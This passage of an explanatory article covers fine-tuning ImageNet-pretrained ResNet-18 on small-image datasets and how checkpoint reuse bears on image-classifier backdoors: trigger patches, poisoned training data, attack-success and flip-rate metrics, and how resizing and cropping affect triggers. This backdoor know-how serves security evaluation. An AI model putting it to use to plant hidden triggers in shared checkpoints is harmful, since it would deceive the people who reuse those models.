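# ImageNet-pretrained networks for small-image classification, and what reusing them means for backdoors

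## Small-image datasets, pretrained checkpoints and backdoors

An ImageNet-pretrained network is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, whose weights other people can download and train further. People commonly reuse these networks even for tiny images, such as those 32 pixels wide, because this saves computation and usually raises accuracy. The user therefore starts from millions of weights that a stranger produced. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that whoever trains a network can give it a backdoor, a hidden rule that ordinary testing does not reveal. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the user's training images, without changing the downloaded network.

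Reusing a pretrained network raises two questions about backdoors. The first is whether starting from a clean downloaded network makes tampered training data more or less dangerous. The second is whether a backdoor already in a downloaded network survives further training on clean data.

### The four datasets

ImageNet held 14,197,122 annotated images in August 2014, but in this field the name nearly always refers to ImageNet-1k, a 1,000-class subset used in an annual recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They searched the web for each class name in several languages, then paid crowd workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object. A hand check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels. The classes are often narrow, including 120 breeds of dog. According to ImageNet's 2017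 contest page, the images had not changed since 2012, so networks "pretrained on ImageNet-1k" in different years have normally trained on the same pictures.

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by labelling parts of an older collection of 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in a hundred classes, so each class has a tenth as many.

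TinyImageNet is a downsampled subset of the ImageNet contest data, according to galilai-group's *Tiny ImageNet*. It contains 200 of the contest's 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Classes | Training images | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | varies; usually scaled and cropped to 224×224 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
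| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 100,000 | 500 |

A network pretrained on ImageNet-1k has already learned to tell TinyImageNet's 200 classes apart, probably from larger copies of many of the same photographs. Such a network's high accuracy on TinyImageNet is therefore weaker evidence that its features transfer to new data than high accuracy on CIFAR would be.

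A 224×224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32×32 one, but a network can still learn to classify objects at the smaller size. In *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) shrank all of ImageNet-1k to 32×32 and trained a network on it. Its top-1 error on the validation images was 40.96%, about the same as the 40.7% that AlexNet reached in 2012 on full-sized images. At 64×64, their best network had an error of 32.34%. Most of the information about what an object is evidently survives the shrinking, though extra detail still helps.

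The small datasets also differ considerably in difficulty. *BackdoorBench* (2024), by Wu, Chen and colleagues, compares backdoor attacks and defences under common conditions. In this benchmark, after ordinary training, the same 18-layer design correctly classified 93.65% of test images from CIFAR-10 but only 57.81% from TinyImageNet.

### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a file of trained network weights that others can load and reuse. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, the core of this file is a dictionary that maps each layer to its weights and biases (Inkawhich, 2018, *Saving and Loading Models*). The dictionary also holds the running averages that some layers collect during training to rescale the signals passing through them. A checkpoint for resuming an interrupted training run adds the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the number of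 passes made through the data and the latest training loss, which makes the file two to three times as large. None of this identifies the training images or shows whether anyone altered them.

It helps to split the classifier in two. The backbone $g$, with weights $\theta$, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers called features. The head $f$, with weights $\phi$, turns the features into one score per class. The classifier's answer $F(x)$ is the class $c$ with the highest score:

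$$F(x) = \arg\max_c \; f_\phi\big(g_\theta(x)\big)_c$$

A head trained on ImageNet-1k outputs 1,000 scores, so a user with ten classes replaces it with a ten-output head and keeps only the backbone, which a stranger trained.

### Three ways to train

The user can now choose among the options below. They all reduce the total error (loss) on the new training images, but they differ in which weights can change and what values those weights start from.

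Linear probing keeps the downloaded backbone frozen and trains only the new head, typically a single linear layer. It takes little computation because the backbone is never updated. Its accuracy depends entirely on the quality of the downloaded features, so researchers often use it to evaluate a backbone rather than to get the best possible classifier. In the medical-image experiments of *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), it required the least computation of all the strategies compared and performed worst.

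Full fine-tuning trains the new head and all the backbone weights together, with the backbone starting from the checkpoint. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) define fine-tuning the same way in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, and distinguish it from linear probing, which updates only the last layer.

Training from scratch uses the same architecture but starts from random weights instead of a checkpoint. It serves as the control, because without it one cannot tell whether a good result comes from the downloaded weights or from the network's design. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) ran all three procedures on 12 datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, to separate these two explanations.

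Papers sometimes describe linear probing as fine-tuning. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) took an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, gave it a 200-class output layer for TinyImageNet and froze all the original weights, but described this as following "general fine-tuning practices". This mislabelling is a nuisance when comparing accuracy, but it can reverse the meaning of a security result. A frozen backbone keeps all the weights from the supplied checkpoint, including any that implement a backdoor, whereas full fine-tuning may overwrite those. A claim that a backdoor "survives fine-tuning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layers were trained.

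### A backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier

A CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor can do as well on ordinary pictures as any other of its kind, but label any picture with a small white square in the bottom right corner "airplane". The square is the trigger, "airplane" is the attacker's target class, and the backdoor is the hidden rule that connects them. The user's own test pictures don't contain the square, so testing on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. In the attack Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts the network only if its accuracy on held-out images is above some level, so the attacker has to keep the accuracy above that level.

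A backdoored classifier has to recognise objects and also detect the square, which overrides its normal prediction. The user normally chooses the architecture, so an attacker cannot add a separate network for the second task, and both functions have to fit into one set of weights. Poisoned data, meaning training examples that an attacker has altered, can bring this about because ordinary training does not distinguish patterns the user wants from patterns an attacker has added. If enough training pictures with the square are labelled "airplane", the network learns to treat the square as a reliable sign of that class, just as it does with wings.

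In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a CIFAR-10 classifier on a backbone pretrained on another image collection, STL-10. They poisoned a fifth of the training samples in the target class with a BadNets-type trigger. The classifier still labelled 85.04% of clean test images correctly. With the trigger added, it assigned 92.21% of test images from the other classes to the target class.

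A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an image that an attacker has subtly altered to exploit an accidental weakness in an honestly trained network. It also differs from malicious code in a model file, which attacks the user's computer when the file is opened and can leave the classifier's answers unchanged.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$,

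$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : F(x_i) = y_i\}}{N}$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's class. Write $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added and $t$ for the target class. Two versions are in use, and they differ in whether images that belong to the target class anyway are counted:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{\#\{i : F(T(x_i)) = t\}}{N}$$

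$$\text{ASR}_{\text{others}} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq t,\; F(T(x_i)) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq t\}}$$

Zhang and colleagues use the version of ASR that excludes target-class images. Wu and colleagues do not explicitly exclude them in their definition, but they add that ASR and "robust accuracy" (the share of triggered images that are still assigned their original class) cannot sum to more than one. That is guaranteed only if target-class images are excluded. Otherwise, when the target class is "airplane", a triggered airplane image that the classifier labels "airplane" would count towards both.

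The choice matters because even a model with no backdoor has an ASR above zero. Suppose a two-class test set is balanced, the classifier is right 90% of the time on each class, and the trigger has no effect. The classifier then assigns the target label to 90% of the target-class images and, by mistake, to 10% of the others. Counting all images, the ASR is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. Leaving out the target class lowers it to 10%, all of which comes from the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

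The stricter flip rate removes those as well. It counts an image only if its true class is not the target, the classifier did not already assign it to the target, and adding the trigger changes the answer to the target:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq t,\; F(x_i) \neq t,\; F(T(x_i)) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq t\}}$$

The following figures are the scores of a hypothetical harmless classifier that is 90% accurate on every class, spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes and ignores the trigger.

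| Classes in a balanced test set | ASR, all images | ASR, target class left out | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 10 (as in CIFAR-10) | 10% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 200 (as in TinyImageNet) | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0% |

Real experiments show the same effect. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports both the all-images ASR and the flip rate for several attacks. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with the two classes "tumor" and "no tumor", an older attack called Latent had an ASR of 57.02% against a 50-layer network, but a flip rate of only 1.89%. On the ten handwritten digits of MNIST, one of the paper's own backdoors had an ASR of 10.37% after the networks were fine-tuned on clean digits. Without the trigger, the same networks assigned 10.32% of the images to the target digit, and the flip rate was 0.04%. Both attacks failed almost completely, and most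 of the ASR came from images that the networks would have assigned to the target class, correctly or not, without the trigger.

The flip rate also has limits. A trigger that covers part of an object may change a few answers by damaging the picture, even if the network has no backdoor, so it is still worth applying the same trigger to a clean network for comparison. Some attacks have no target class and aim only at wrong answers. Jin and colleagues include one of these, NeuBA, whose original "ASR" is the share of triggered images that the network misclassifies in any way, so it is not comparable with the other figures.

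### Where the attacker gets in

Zhang and colleagues sort the threats to someone who reuses a network into three cases, according to what the attacker has tampered with.

When the checkpoint is clean but the data is poisoned, an attacker has supplied some of the user's training pictures. Zhang and colleagues assume that this attacker does not know which backbone the user will choose. The question is whether the same poisoned pictures plant a stronger or a weaker backdoor in a pretrained network than in one trained from scratch.

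In the reverse case, the checkpoint is backdoored and the user's data is clean. A dishonest provider may have planted the backdoor, a third party may have added it to a good checkpoint and uploaded the result, or somebody may have poisoned the data an honest provider used for pretraining. The main measure is persistence, which is how much of the backdoor's effect remains after the user has trained on clean images. The attack is difficult because the user discards the old head, and with it any direct link from the white square to a class called "airplane". The backdoor therefore has to act through the features, and the new head has to learn to respond to it. Attackers in the literature either guess the user's task in advance or settle for making the new classifier less accurate whenever the trigger appears.

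When the backbone and the training pictures are both compromised, they may carry the same trigger, for instance because one supplier provided both. Cleaning only one can then leave the trigger in the other working. Two attackers acting independently could also produce this case, each with their own trigger and target class. A high ASR in such an experiment cannot be used to answer either of the two main questions, since the backbone or the data alone could have caused it. Answering them requires separate runs, one with a clean backbone and one with clean data.

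## How an ImageNet network is adapted to small images

An ImageNet checkpoint does not fit a small-image dataset without changes. Replacing the 1,000-class head takes one line of code. The user can handle the difference in image size in several ways, and the choice affects the accuracy, the amount of computation and the size of any trigger when it reaches the network.

### Loading ResNet-18

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the ResNet family of networks to make very deep networks easier to train. A ResNet is a convolutional network: each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input, and each filter produces a map of its responses, called a channel. Most of the layers sit in blocks. A block computes a correction $\mathcal{F}(x)$ to its input $x$ and adds the two:

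$$y = \mathcal{F}(x) + x$$

If a block works best when its output equals its input, training only has to push $\mathcal{F}$ towards zero. The 18 layers of ResNet-18, the smallest of the ImageNet ResNets, are an initial convolution, two convolutions in each of eight blocks, and a head.

Many people load the network through torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the network has 11,689,512 weights. The loader checks the downloaded file against a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. This catches a damaged download but doesn't show how the weights were trained. The loader sets the number of classes to the checkpoint's 1,000, so the user loads the complete network and then replaces the head.

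### From image to feature map

A layer with a stride of 2 moves its filters two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the map. ResNet-18 halves them five times: in the initial convolution, in the max-pooling layer after it (which keeps only the largest value in each small window), and at the start of the last three of its four groups of blocks. The final map is therefore 1/32 as wide and as high as the image. It has 512 channels.

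The first row below takes its map sizes from He and colleagues and its computing cost, in billions of multiply-add operations per image, from PyTorch. The other rows are calculated from the layers' strides. "Replaced" refers to a modification for small images described below.

| Input | First layers | Map entering the blocks | Final map | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | original | 56×56 | 7×7×512 | 1.81 |
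| 64×64 | original | 16×16 | 2×2×512 | 0.15 |
| 32×32 | original | 8×8 | 1×1×512 | 0.04 |
| 32×32 | replaced | 32×32 | 4×4×512 | 0.56 |
| 64×64 | replaced | 64×64 | 8×8×512 | 2.2 |

The unmodified network accepts 32-pixel images without an error, since PyTorch's *resnet18* lists a minimum image size of 1×1 pixel, but much of the network is then idle. Three of the four 3×3 convolutions in the last group work on a 1×1 map, so eight of each filter's nine positions fall outside the map, where the software fills in zeros. The other convolution has a 2×2 input and uses four of its nine positions. In total, about 6.9 million of the backbone's 11.2 million weights multiply only zeros. Training cannot improve these weights because they have no effect on the network's output.

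The remaining weights are still useful. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, on 32×32 CIFAR images. The pretrained network outperformed the same network trained from random weights.

### Enlarging the image or replacing the first layers

The simplest method is to enlarge the images. Kornblith and colleagues rescaled the images in all 12 of their datasets to the size each network had used on ImageNet, between 224 and 331 pixels per side. This keeps every pretrained weight in use, but enlarging an image from 32 to 224 pixels per side multiplies the computation by 49. The software fills in the new pixels by blending their neighbours, so the enlarged image gains no detail and is blurrier than the photographs in ImageNet.

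The alternative is to keep the image small and shrink it less inside the network. The user replaces the initial 7×7 convolution, which has a stride of 2, with a 3×3 convolution with a stride of 1, and removes the max-pooling layer. The network then halves the image's width and height only three times, so a 32×32 image ends as a 4×4 map. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) uses this kind of first layer in its CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18.

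Replacing the initial convolution discards its 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408 pretrained weights, less than 0.1% of the backbone. Removing max-pooling discards none, because it has no weights. The later layers still fit, because the new convolution also outputs 64 channels, but their weights were trained together with the old filters. Until the user trains the new filters, the later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Ordinary linear probing therefore makes little sense after this change, because it would never train the random first layer.

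The replacement layers keep objects closer to the scale the blocks were trained on. An object that fills a 224-pixel picture spans 56 positions on the map entering the blocks. One that fills a 32-pixel picture spans 32 positions with the replacement layers, but only 8 with the original ones.

Replacing the first layers is harder to justify for TinyImageNet. The modified network needs about 2.2 billion operations for each 64-pixel image, more than the original needs for a 224-pixel image, and the user still loses the first layer's pretrained weights.

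"ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10" can thus refer to networks whose final feature maps have 1, 16 or 49 positions. Comparing pretrained and random weights is informative only if both networks use the same input size and first layers.

### Normalising the pixels

The checkpoint also comes with a recipe for preparing images. For ResNet-18, PyTorch gives the following steps: resize the image to 256 pixels, cut out the central 224×224 square, rescale the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, then subtract a mean $m$ from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation $s$:

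$$x' = \frac{x - m}{s}, \qquad m = (0.485,\ 0.456,\ 0.406), \quad s = (0.229,\ 0.224,\ 0.225)$$

The three numbers are for red, green and blue. A white pixel becomes about (2.25, 2.43, 2.64) and a black one about (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80). The pretrained filters were learned from inputs on this scale, so a user normally keeps the ImageNet numbers instead of computing new ones from CIFAR.

Other checkpoints need different preprocessing. According to PyTorch's general instructions, preprocessing can differ even between versions of the weights for one network, and the wrong choice may lower accuracy. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* for the model library timm shows how to read the settings from the checkpoint's configuration instead of assuming the usual defaults.

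The central crop suits photographs with some background around the object, but on a 32-pixel image it removes two pixels from every side, or 23% of the area. Kornblith and colleagues compared whole and cropped images on validation data. Cropping usually helped, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the better choice depended on the network.

### Global average pooling

The head needs one list of numbers, whatever the size of the final map. Global average pooling produces it by replacing each channel with its average over all positions. If $A_{ijk}$ is the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of an $H \times W$ map, the pooled feature is

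$$z_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} A_{ijk}$$

For ResNet-18 this gives 512 features at any input size. With a 1×1 map, pooling does nothing, since the average of a single number is that number. *Universal Pooling* (2019) reports a similar case, in which the map for a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has the same size before and after the last pooling step.

The method comes from *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013). Earlier networks usually turned the final map into one long list and passed it to fully connected layers, in which every input has a separate weight for every output. For a 7×7×512 map and 1,000 classes, one such layer would need about 25 million weights, more than twice as many as all of ResNet-18. These layers easily memorise the training data. *Network In Network* instead has the last convolutional layer produce one channel per class and uses each channel's average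 as that class's score, which leaves no weights to fit after the convolutions.

With pooling, their network had a test error of 10.41% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the pooling with a fully connected layer raised the error to 11.59%, or to 10.88% with dropout, which reduces memorisation by randomly switching off inputs during training. Pooling improved on the better alternative by less than half a percentage point, but it used fewer weights.

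ResNet-18 keeps the pooling but adds a linear head after it. For class $c$, with weights $W_{ck}$ and a constant $b_c$ called the bias, the score is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k W_{ck}\, z_k$$

Substituting the definition of $z_k$ and changing the order of the sums gives

$$s_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\Big(b_c + \sum_k W_{ck}\, A_{ijk}\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the score the head would give to a single position of the map. Applying a linear head to pooled features therefore gives the same result as applying it at every position and averaging the scores. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) uses this to draw heat maps of the image regions that contribute most to a class. *Weakly-supervised fire segmentation by visualizing intermediate CNN layers* (2021) builds the equivalent network, in which a 1×1 convolution scores each position before the pooling.

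This identity also shows how pooling can dilute a local pattern. Suppose a trigger adds 10 to the "airplane" score at just one position. The final score rises by 10/49, or about 0.2, on a 7×7 map, by 0.63 on a 4×4 map and by the full 10 on a 1×1 map. In practice the dilution is weaker, because a trigger can influence many positions at once. The strides and filter sizes imply that each position in the final map can respond to an area 435 pixels wide, wider than the image itself. Training can also increase the response at a single position.

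### Replacing the head

A linear head with 512 inputs and $K$ classes has $512K$ weights and $K$ biases, or $513K$ parameters in total.

| Dataset | Classes | Parameters in the head | Share of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 513,000 | 4.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 102,600 | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 51,300 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,130 | 0.05% |

After the head is replaced, more than 99% of the parameters in a classifier for any of the small datasets still come from the checkpoint. The ImageNet head's share of the parameters varies with the network. It is 37% in MobileNet-v2, a compact design for phones, according to *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (Qian, Hayes and colleagues, 2020).

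Qian and colleagues also tested how much a learned head contributes by removing it and using the pooled channels directly as class scores, much as Lin and colleagues had done. When they did this with a different architecture, a DenseNet-BC trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell only from 77.61% to 76.90%. Convolutional layers can evidently separate the classes almost entirely on their own when they are trained for the task. A frozen ImageNet backbone isn't trained on the new task, so it needs a new head.

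In current torchvision, the replacement looks like this:

```python
from torch import nn
from torchvision.models import resnet18, ResNet18_Weights

weights = ResNet18_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V1
model = resnet18(weights=weights)      # arrives with 1,000 outputs

for p in model.parameters():           # linear probing only:
    p.requires_grad = False            # freeze the loaded weights

model.fc = nn.Linear(model.fc.in_features, 10)   # new random head
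preprocess = weights.transforms()      # resize, crop, normalise
```

For full fine-tuning, the user leaves out the loop. The new head comes after the loop so that its weights remain trainable. The timm library loads the network and replaces its head in a single call, in which the user specifies the number of classes.

Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and let all the tokens exchange information in every layer. Some models add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch, and pass only its final value to the head. Others average the patch tokens, much as ResNet-18 averages positions, and the averaging identity above still holds if a linear head acts directly on that average. Hugging Face's *Feature Extraction* shows how to get either kind of output from timm before or after pooling.

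Replacing the head of a transformer works the same way, but image size also determines how many patches the model processes. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image yields 196 patches and a 32-pixel image only four. Most of these models add a learned position embedding to each patch, and the user has to interpolate these embeddings when the number of patches changes.

### Choosing which layers to train, and how fast

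*Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017), PyTorch's official introduction to the subject, trains ResNet-18 to distinguish ants from bees, once by full fine-tuning and once by linear probing. Linear probing takes about half as long on a CPU. The saving is limited because every image still has to pass through the whole backbone. If the images are the same in every epoch, the user can compute their features once and store them to avoid repeating this computation.

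A common compromise between these options is to freeze the layers nearest the input and train the later ones, on the theory that early layers detect edges and colours that every task needs. Chen and colleagues found that this assumption is not always safe. In their ResNet-50 experiments on 12 datasets, the lowest layer was never the most transferable, apparently because it is sensitive to changes in the appearance of the images.

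The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each training step moves the weights $w$ in the direction that reduces the loss $L$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w)$$

Kaiming He and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 when training from random weights on ImageNet. Fine-tuning normally uses a lower rate, because large steps can destroy the pretrained features. Qian and colleagues used 0.01 to fine-tune ResNet-18, and Chilamkurthy uses 0.001. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, a guide for the Keras software library, recommends training the new head first and then, optionally, unfreezing the backbone and training it at a very low rate.

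The best learning rate depends on the network and the batch size (the number of images per step), so Kornblith and colleagues searched for it in each case. They tried rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 for fine-tuning and from 0.001 to 1.0 for training from scratch, which generally worked better with higher rates. Chen and colleagues used 0.01 for both to make the comparison fair, but this may have put the networks trained from scratch at a disadvantage.

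Chen and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights. They divided the distance between the fine-tuned weights and random weights by the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the checkpoint, then averaged this ratio over the layers. The ratio was 7.79 for CIFAR-10, 5.59 for CIFAR-100, and 106 for a set of flower photographs with only 1,088 training images. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the backbone much closer to the checkpoint than to random weights, even when every weight is free to change, and particularly when the user has little data. These distances alone don't show whether a backdoor would survive, since a small change in the right weights might remove it.

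### Batch-normalisation statistics

Freezing the weights does not necessarily freeze the backbone. After each convolution, ResNet-18 applies batch normalisation, which rescales every channel:

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trainable weights, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In training mode, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of images, and the software also updates a running average of each. In evaluation mode, the network uses the running averages, which at first come from ImageNet.

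PyTorch chooses between the two by mode alone, so freezing weights with `requires_grad = False` has no effect on the choice. Chilamkurthy's tutorial switches the whole network to training mode at the start of every pass through the data, even in the example with a frozen backbone. ResNet-18 stores 9,600 of these means and variances, nearly twice the number of parameters in a CIFAR-10 head, and in that example they all shift from their ImageNet values towards those of the ant and bee images. The example in Keras's *transfer learning* guide avoids this by running the frozen backbone in inference mode, Keras's name for evaluation mode.

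Two experiments with "frozen" backbones can therefore produce different features. This matters when the backbone may contain a backdoor, because new statistics change the signals that reach its weights.

In full fine-tuning, updating the averages is usually intended. Kornblith and colleagues found it useful to update them faster. At each step they kept a fraction $\max(1 - 10/s,\ 0.9)$ of the old average, where $s$ is the number of steps in one pass through the data. With CIFAR's 50,000 images in batches of 256, $s$ is about 195 and the fraction about 0.95. After one pass, less than 0.01% of the original ImageNet average remains. Kornblith and colleagues call this fraction "momentum", but in PyTorch the word means the fraction taken from the new batch, so copying a value from one to the other reverses its meaning.

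### What resizing does to a trigger

Resizing an image also resizes any trigger in it. A patch $p$ pixels wide on an image $n$ pixels wide becomes $p \times n'/n$ pixels wide when the image is resized to a width of $n'$. The sizes below are calculated from this formula, not measured in experiments, and they do not give the attack success rate.

| Patch | Drawn on an image of | Image resized to | Patch after resizing |
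|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 32×32 | 224×224 | 21×21 |
| 3×3 | 64×64 | 224×224 | 10.5×10.5 |
| 5×5 | 224×224 | 64×64 | 1.4×1.4 |
| 5×5 | 224×224 | 32×32 | 0.7×0.7 |

Enlarging an image keeps the share of it that the patch covers the same, at 0.88% for a 3×3 patch on a 32×32 picture. But the patch becomes a large, slightly blurred square that the network's filters can respond to in detail. Shrinking is more destructive. A 5×5 patch designed for 224-pixel images becomes smaller than one pixel at 32×32, so any fine pattern inside it disappears, leaving at most a faint change of colour in one pixel or a few neighbouring ones.

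The trigger's relative size therefore depends on whether an experimenter adds it before or after resizing. A 3×3 patch added to a CIFAR image that is already 224 pixels wide covers only 0.018% of the picture, one forty-ninth of the share it would cover if added before resizing. Two papers could both report a "3×3 trigger on CIFAR-10" but use patches of these two different relative sizes.

The order also implies what access the attacker has. Someone who supplies poisoned 32-pixel files can only add the trigger before resizing. Even a single pixel then becomes roughly 7×7 at 224 pixels, so they cannot produce a sharp 5×5 pattern at that size. Adding a trigger after resizing requires either access to the user's preprocessing or original images that are already large.

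The colour of a patch also depends on whether it is added before or after normalisation. Setting every colour channel to 1 produces a white patch before normalisation, but a light, slightly reddish grey one if the image has already been normalised with the ImageNet means and standard deviations.

Cropping can remove most of a trigger. Under PyTorch's standard recipe, a 3×3 patch in the very corner of a 32-pixel image becomes 24×24 when the image is resized to 256. The central crop then cuts 16 pixels from each side, which leaves an 8×8 piece, a ninth of the patch. In training, Chilamkurthy also uses random crops, some of which leave out the corner, and random horizontal flips, which move the patch from the bottom right to the bottom left. A low attack success rate after such preprocessing may mean only that little of the trigger reached the network.

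## Accuracy experiments: pretrained weights against random weights

Experimenters measure the benefit of an ImageNet checkpoint by training the same architecture both from the checkpoint and from random weights. In the experiments below, pretraining raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.1 to 5.4 percentage points. The gain depends heavily on the size of the input images and on how well the experimenter trained the randomly initialized network.

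### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

The 2018 comparison by Kornblith and colleagues is still the standard reference. It covers 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, each tested on 12 datasets. Of the 192 combinations, full fine-tuning was more accurate than training from scratch in 189 and more accurate than linear probing in 179. Training from scratch did better than fine-tuning in only three cases, all on a set of aircraft photographs whose classes are much finer than ImageNet's.

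A gain of one percentage point means more at 98% accuracy, where it halves the errors, than at 50%. Before averaging over datasets, Kornblith and colleagues therefore converted each accuracy $p$ to log odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a network's ImageNet accuracy correlated with its average accuracy on the 12 datasets at 0.99 after linear probing and 0.96 after full fine-tuning. The correlation was only 0.55 when networks were trained from scratch, but it rose to 0.86 on the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images, which include CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With that much data, a better architecture tends to help even without its pretrained weights.

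These figures come from networks that the researchers trained on ImageNet themselves, all with the same settings. When they used public checkpoints for linear probing, the correlation fell to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant, because the checkpoints had been trained with different methods. Some were trained with label smoothing, for example, which teaches the network to give the labeled class a probability slightly below 1. Such techniques changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but made the frozen features much worse for other tasks. They mattered far less after full fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a public checkpoint for linear probing.

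Starting from a checkpoint also saves time. Kornblith and colleagues counted the epochs (passes through the training data) an Inception v4 network needed to reach 90% of the best odds of a correct answer. For a network whose accuracy peaks at 98%, that threshold is about 97.8%. Fine-tuning needed 26 epochs on average and training from scratch needed 444, about 17 times as many. These figures exclude the original training on ImageNet, which someone else has already done.

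### CIFAR accuracy with enlarged images

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three of Kornblith and colleagues' 16 networks on enlarged CIFAR images. The last row is an average calculated from their figures for all 16.

| Network | CIFAR-10, linear probing | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, linear probing | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning |
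|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v2 | 88.6 | 93.7 | 95.7 | 70.6 | 75.2 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 84.5 |
| NASNet-A Large | 93.8 | 96.1 | 98.0 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 87.7 |
| Average of 16 | 91.6 | 94.9 | 97.1 | 75.3 | 79.0 | 85.1 |

Full fine-tuning beat training from scratch by an average of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.0 on CIFAR-100. The gain ranged across networks from 1.4 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 4.4 to 8.5 on CIFAR-100.

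Linear probing did worse than training from scratch with all 16 networks on both datasets. It does better on small datasets. On a set of cat and dog breeds with 3,680 training images, linear probing of ResNet-50 gave 91.5%, against 78.1% from scratch. CIFAR has 50,000 training images, which is enough for a network that starts from random weights to learn features that suit the task better than frozen ImageNet features. A user therefore had to change the backbone as well as the head to benefit from one of these checkpoints on CIFAR.

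The best results on CIFAR at the time came from networks trained from random weights. Kornblith and colleagues list 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on CIFAR-100 for networks trained with AutoAugment, a method that searches automatically for the most useful ways to distort training images. The best pretrained network, a fine-tuned NASNet-A Large, reached 98.0% and 87.5% after the researchers removed test images that also occur in ImageNet.

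The training methods differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it does show how much the method matters. AutoAugment's results are 2.4 and 8.3 points above the best that Kornblith and colleagues achieved from random weights, which is more than the average gain from pretraining. Fine-tuning also improved with a different method. In an earlier version of their paper, Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned a public NASNet checkpoint with dropout and other regularisation, and reached 98.4% and 88.2%. Pretraining is an easy way to get high accuracy on CIFAR, but careful training from random weights can match it.

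### Why accuracy is lower at 32 pixels

Accuracy is much lower in experiments that leave CIFAR images at their original size. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 32-pixel images for 100 epochs, with random crops and flips as the only augmentation. Starting from the ImageNet checkpoint instead of random weights raised accuracy from 84.9% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.6% to 66.3% on CIFAR-100.

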